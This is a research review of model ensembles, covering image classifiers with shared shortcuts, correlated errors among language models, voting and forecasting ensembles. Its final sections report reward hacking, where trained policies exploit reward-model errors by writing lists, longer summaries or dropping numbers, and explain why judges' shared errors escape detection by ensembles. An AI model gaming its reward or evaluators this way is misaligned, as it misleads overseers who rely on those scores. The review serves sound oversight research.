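Even a much weaker model could help. CLIP-S without any ImageNet training was right on only 63% of images, yet adding it to ResNet-50 raised accuracy to about 78%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also started from BiT-1k, which had 82.9% accuracy, and added only models with 77.4% or less. The ensemble reached 86.7%. They chose which models to add based on the ensemble's accuracy, so part of this gain may come from selection.

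But diversity isn't enough when one member is far better. The next table shows the effect of averaging ResNet-50 with stronger models. The last column, calculated from the published figures, estimates the share of images that only ResNet-50 got right.

| Stronger model | Alone | With ResNet-50 | Only ResNet-50 right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 80.9% | 81.0% | 3.4% |
| BiT-1k | 82.9% | 84.3% | 4.6% |
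| ALIGN | 84.7% | 85.5% | 4.2% |
| CLIP-L | 85.0% | 85.4% | 3.8% |
| ViT-G/14 | 88.9% | 88.4% | 2.6% |
| MPL | 90.2% | 89.0% | 1.7% |

MPL and ResNet-50 disagreed more often than BiT-1k and ResNet-50 did, but MPL was right in about 90% of these disagreements. ResNet-50 could therefore correct few of MPL's errors and could override many of its right answers. Giving ResNet-50 a smaller weight might have avoided the loss.

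These results are compatible with the 2023 findings. Abe and colleagues created diversity through penalties or architectures, and in the 2021 experiments, too, changing the architecture or objective alone produced only modest gains. The large gains came from models trained on other data, which may have supplied knowledge ResNet-50 lacked. The 2021 study can't separate the benefit of that knowledge from the benefit of diversity itself. It also tested all its ensembles on ordinary ImageNet images, so it doesn't show that the gains hold under distribution shift.

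### When all strong members share a shortcut

The OOD tests in both papers by Abe and colleagues also don't include a shift where a shortcut planted in the training images is reversed in the test images. CIFAR-10.1 repeats the original data collection, and although its shift more than doubled the ResNet 18 ensemble's Brier score, it doesn't reverse a planted shortcut. Neither do CINIC-10 or the corrupted images. In the survey by Miller and colleagues, ID accuracy predicted accuracy on CINIC-10 almost perfectly. On data like these, choosing the strongest members on ID data is almost bound to work.

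When all the strong members rely on the same shortcut, the argument about confidence favours diversity instead. Suppose four members that rely on blue sky each assign a probability of 0.02 to "bird" for an image of a bird on a lawn. They are confident and wrong, so a member can differ much from the others only by moving towards the right answer or, with more than two classes, towards another wrong one. Replacing one of them with a member that relies on outlines and assigns 0.9 to "bird" lowers the ensemble's loss from 3.91 to 1.43.

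The ensemble's answer is still wrong despite the lower loss, as it was in the earlier collection of nine blue-sky members and one outline member. Correcting it would take three outline members out of four.

The equivalence theorems imply that if an infinitely large network relies on the sky as a shortcut, the average of infinitely many smaller ones gives the same wrong answers. In that case, neither adding random members nor building a larger network of the same kind helps.

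The data on which a method rewards disagreement also matters. The 2023 experiments rewarded it on labelled training images, which large networks mostly classify correctly. D-BAT and DivDis reward it on unlabelled images from the new setting, where all members may be wrong. In their review of earlier methods, Abe and colleagues list improvements for both and attribute them to the additional data. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to diversity training that uses only the labelled training set.

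In experiments by Benoit and colleagues, whether a stronger pre-trained network or D-BAT helped more depended on the dataset. On Office-Home, switching to a stronger network helped far more than D-BAT did. On Waterbirds with a perfect shortcut, the same switch barely helped, while D-BAT more than doubled the ResNet50's worst-group accuracy. That gain depended on having unlabelled images from the new setting and choosing perfectly between the members.

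## Ensembles of language models and reward models

Combining strong image models helped most when the models were trained on different data. Large language models share much of their training data, so models from different companies may differ less than expected. Most studies of this question measure how often language models make the same mistakes on ordinary benchmarks, and only a few test ensembles under a real distribution shift.

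### How often language models make the same mistake

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

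| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models that shared neither. On Helm, the fitted trend gives 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate.

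Some of the agreement between models' errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, accurate models tend to agree on the right answer, which the leaderboard counts as a shared error. These questions make up a larger share of a more accurate model's recorded errors because it makes fewer real ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that also uses the models' probabilities:

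$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer if each samples from its own probabilities. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies as these two that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two such models that are right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2/3=81.3\%$ of them. If the actual models agree on 88%, their similarity is 0.36.

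They applied this measure to 130 models on two benchmarks, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, overall and within individual subjects. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and differences in question difficulty explained little of it. Like the leaderboard study, this study measures shared errors on fixed benchmarks and doesn't test models under distribution shift.

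### When a vote beats the best member

If accurate models share many errors, voting among them corrects little. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested this with 30 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, and 29 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. (This is a different Kim from the 2025 study.) The MMLU-Pro experiment covered all 31,900 possible groups of two, three or four models. It measured only shared errors, with no distribution shift.

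In every group, at least one member correctly answered some questions that the best member got wrong. But the majority vote was more accurate than the best member in only 10% of cases among groups of three on MMLU-Pro. This comparison slightly favours the best member, because Kim identified it on the same questions. When he used half the questions to identify it and the other half for the comparison, the vote was more accurate in 19% of cases.

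Kim then checked whether five measures of diversity predict the vote's gain over the best member. The table gives the results for groups of three on MMLU-Pro. The second column shows the share of each measure's variation explained by the accuracy of the best and average members. The last two columns are rank correlations with the gain.

| Measure | Explained by accuracy | Correlation with gain | After controlling for accuracy |
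| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one of a pair wrong | 98.9% | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| Exactly one of a pair wrong | 92.2% | −0.67 | 0.29 |
| Both of a pair wrong | 85.7% | −0.45 | −0.43 |
| Overlap of a pair's errors | 56.4% | 0.54 | −0.23 |
| Focal diversity | 45.2% | −0.54 | 0.05 |

Overlap is the number of questions both models get wrong divided by the number at least one gets wrong. Focal diversity is high when a member's errors rarely coincide with the others'.

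The first measure nearly duplicates the members' average error rate (their rank correlation is 0.99), so groups that score high on it contain weaker models, which can outvote the best one. This may explain why diversity appears to hurt, and overlapping errors appear to help, in the third column.

The first three measures are also tied together by simple arithmetic. For any pair of models,

$$\text{average error rate} = \text{share both wrong} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{share exactly one wrong}$$

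Suppose two models are each right on 80% of the questions. If exactly one is wrong on 20% of them, both are wrong on 10%. If exactly one is wrong on 40%, they are never both wrong. At a fixed average accuracy, therefore, the more questions only one model gets wrong, the fewer both get wrong.

Groups of models that shared more errors gained less from voting, and this was the most stable association after controlling for accuracy. The correlation was −0.55 on TruthfulQA and mostly between −0.18 and −0.57 across Kim's other checks. It was weakest on hard questions, and close to zero in a pool of Chinese models. Shared errors were also little use for picking winning groups of three, since ranking by them put a winning group above a losing one only 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

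The audit is less informative about hard questions because Kim used only the 356 of 500 MMLU-Pro questions for which his program could extract an answer from every model. The other 144 were harder and produced more disagreement.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

How often pairs of models fail on the same question doesn't determine how often a whole group does. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model in a group of up to 67 answered the same question incorrectly. That rate limits the accuracy of any method that outputs one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by choosing a model for each question. On a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 5.2%, so no such method could exceed 94.8% accuracy. The best single model reached 83.6%.

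When dozens of models answer questions with only a few options, at least one model is likely to pick the right option by luck, which makes the group look more complementary than it is. Chen found no graduate-level science question that every model got wrong when the questions came with answer options, but when he removed the options, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions.

Chen proves that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine this limit. They don't determine the accuracy of a vote either. Suppose three models each get half of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong, and whether one model is wrong gives no information about whether any other one is. Two patterns of errors fit this description:

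| Models wrong on each question | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One or three | 25% | 25% |
| None or two | 0% | 75% |

Every pair has a correlation of zero in both rows. In the second row, some model always has the right answer, but the vote is usually wrong.

Chen also compared votes with single models, using all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15. On average, a group's vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. As with image classifiers, weaker members often lowered accuracy more than their diversity raised it.

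The result changed when members were similar in accuracy. Chen used six models that answered 74% to 86.5% of the questions correctly, and compared voting among three different models with voting among three answers from the best model. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers. Voting among different models was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. On the mathematics problems, where different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. These experiments again measure shared errors on benchmarks, so they don't show whether the advantage grows under distribution shift.

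### Forecasting events after the training data end

Forecasting involves a real distribution shift, because the questions concern events that happened after the models' training data were collected. In an early experiment, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) combined forecasts from twelve language models and compared them with a human crowd's. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues asked which models such an ensemble should include.

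The study used 113 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose outcomes became known between May and July 2025. The pool contained Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the team had trained for forecasting. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave probabilities close to Gemini's, while those from Grok 4 and the forecasting model differed more.

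The researchers split the ensemble into five equal shares, allowed each model at most three, and tried all 101 possible divisions. The best ensemble had two shares for the forecasting model and one each for Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They then excluded each of these models in turn and found the best ensemble without it.

| Excluded model | Points lost |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 |
| Forecasting model | 0.6 |
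| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok 4 ranked third in individual accuracy, but its forecasts were the hardest to replace. GPT-5 and Gemini could largely replace each other. The score is logarithmic, with 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. A gain of 1.7 points is small, equivalent to raising the probability of the correct outcome from 80% to about 81%.

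Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the ensembles on the same questions, which makes the best one look better than it would on new questions. They give no confidence intervals, and describe the ranking as robust but the exact sizes as indicative. With 113 questions, even the ranking could change. The limit of three shares also prevented any one model from making up the whole ensemble. Most importantly, they had no matching set of questions from before the training cutoffs, so the study shows that a different model can help on new events, but not that difference between models matters more there than on familiar questions.

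*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different language models. If errors have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, averaging $m$ models reduces the variance as much as averaging

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this is about 1.2, although the paper gives 1.3.

This figure overstates how similar the models' weaknesses are, because even perfect forecasters would have correlated errors. If an event with a 30% chance happens, everyone who correctly forecast 30% has the same error. Choosing different models for the ensemble can't remove that part of the error, because it comes from the uncertainty of the event.

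### Reward models and the shift that optimisation causes

A reward model scores each response from a language model to predict how much people would like it. Developers train the reward model on human judgements, then use it to train a language model, called the policy, or to pick the best of several responses. Both uses favour responses that the reward model overrates, which may be quite unlike those it was trained on. If the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking.

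This is a real distribution shift, and optimisation steers it towards responses that the reward model overrates. An ensemble can help if its members overrate different responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with reward models built on T5, an older language model. They pre-trained T5 with five random seeds at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each pre-trained model with another five seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

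These reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one reward model picked the best of many responses, the others scored that response lower than it did. The gap was wider between reward models with different pre-training seeds than between those with the same seed.

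Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the original policy.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five members, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five members, different pre-training seeds | 90.0% |

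Varying the pre-training seed reduced the losses by about a third, more than twice as much as varying the fine-tuning seed. The pre-training seed determined both the initial parameters and the sample of text each copy saw, so part of the benefit may come from different data.

Training policies against the ensembles made reward hacking less common but didn't eliminate it. In the original human-judged data, about 8% of the assistant's responses were lists. After training, the share rose to about half, both for the policy trained against the ensemble and for those trained against three of its members. Policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries twice as long, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones and left out numbers. All members rewarded these changes, so neither averaging their scores nor subtracting a penalty for disagreement prevented them.

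The choice of judge also affected how much reward hacking the researchers could detect. They found more cases in which further training made responses worse when the judge was a separate language model that had not been trained on the same human judgements as the ensemble. A judge trained on those judgements can share the ensemble's errors and miss these cases.

### Later tests of reward ensembles

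Later researchers tried ensembles that need less compute because their members share a pre-trained network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own adapters (small sets of extra parameters) were less prone to reward hacking than members with only separate final layers. But the members still share their pre-training, which limited the fine-tuning ensembles in 2023.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used much more varied members. It trained a small Qwen model to solve school mathematics problems, and the reward was the average of the model's own judgement and those of Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward continued to rise. Optimisation caused a real shift in this test, and the policy could exploit the members' errors even though they came from four developers.

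Choosing reward functions for their diversity hasn't shown a clear advantage over choosing the best individual ones. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained with the two kinds of five-member ensemble had F1 scores, a measure of answer quality, of 0.795 and 0.789. Repeating the diverse version with other seeds gave scores as low as 0.771, so the difference is within the variation between seeds. The experiment compares final performance on mathematics problems and doesn't isolate the effect of distribution shift.

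Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't reveal the most dangerous errors. In a simple version of their model, judge $j$ gives a response the score

$$r_j=q+c+u_j$$

where $q$ is its true quality, $c$ is an error that all judges share, and $u_j$ is the judge's own error. Averaging reduces the effect of the judges' own errors but leaves $c$ unchanged, and the judges' disagreement depends only on $u_j$. Suppose three judges score a response 7, 8 and 9. Its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every judge overrating long responses by 3 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can tell the two apart.

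The more responses a builder searches through, the more likely it is that one has a large shared error. If $v$ is the variance of the ensemble's error, and that error has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overestimate of the best-scoring response among $K$ is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

apart from any constant error that affects all responses to a prompt equally. With 32 responses, an error variance of 1 per judge and a correlation of 0.5 between judges, this limit is 2.63 for one judge and 2.08 for four. Even with infinitely many judges it is 1.86.

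Afrin and Shihab also tested real judges, and found that four of them reduced variance only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. In another experiment, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and up to five judges picked the best. Averaging the scores of all five judges selected a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than an average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). At least one of the 32 answers was correct on about 37% of the problems, so the ensemble failed on most of the problems where it could have picked a correct answer. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average.

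This experiment tests a mild form of the real shift, because the judges select from fixed answers and no policy learns to exploit the judges. The researchers could check these answers, but for open-ended responses they had only other learned judges. Two judges held out of the ensembles tended slightly to rank those responses in opposite orders (correlation −0.21).

Adding another language model as a judge doesn't necessarily provide an independent check. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. To find errors that the whole ensemble shares, builders need evidence from outside it, such as exact answers or new human ratings of the trained policy's responses.
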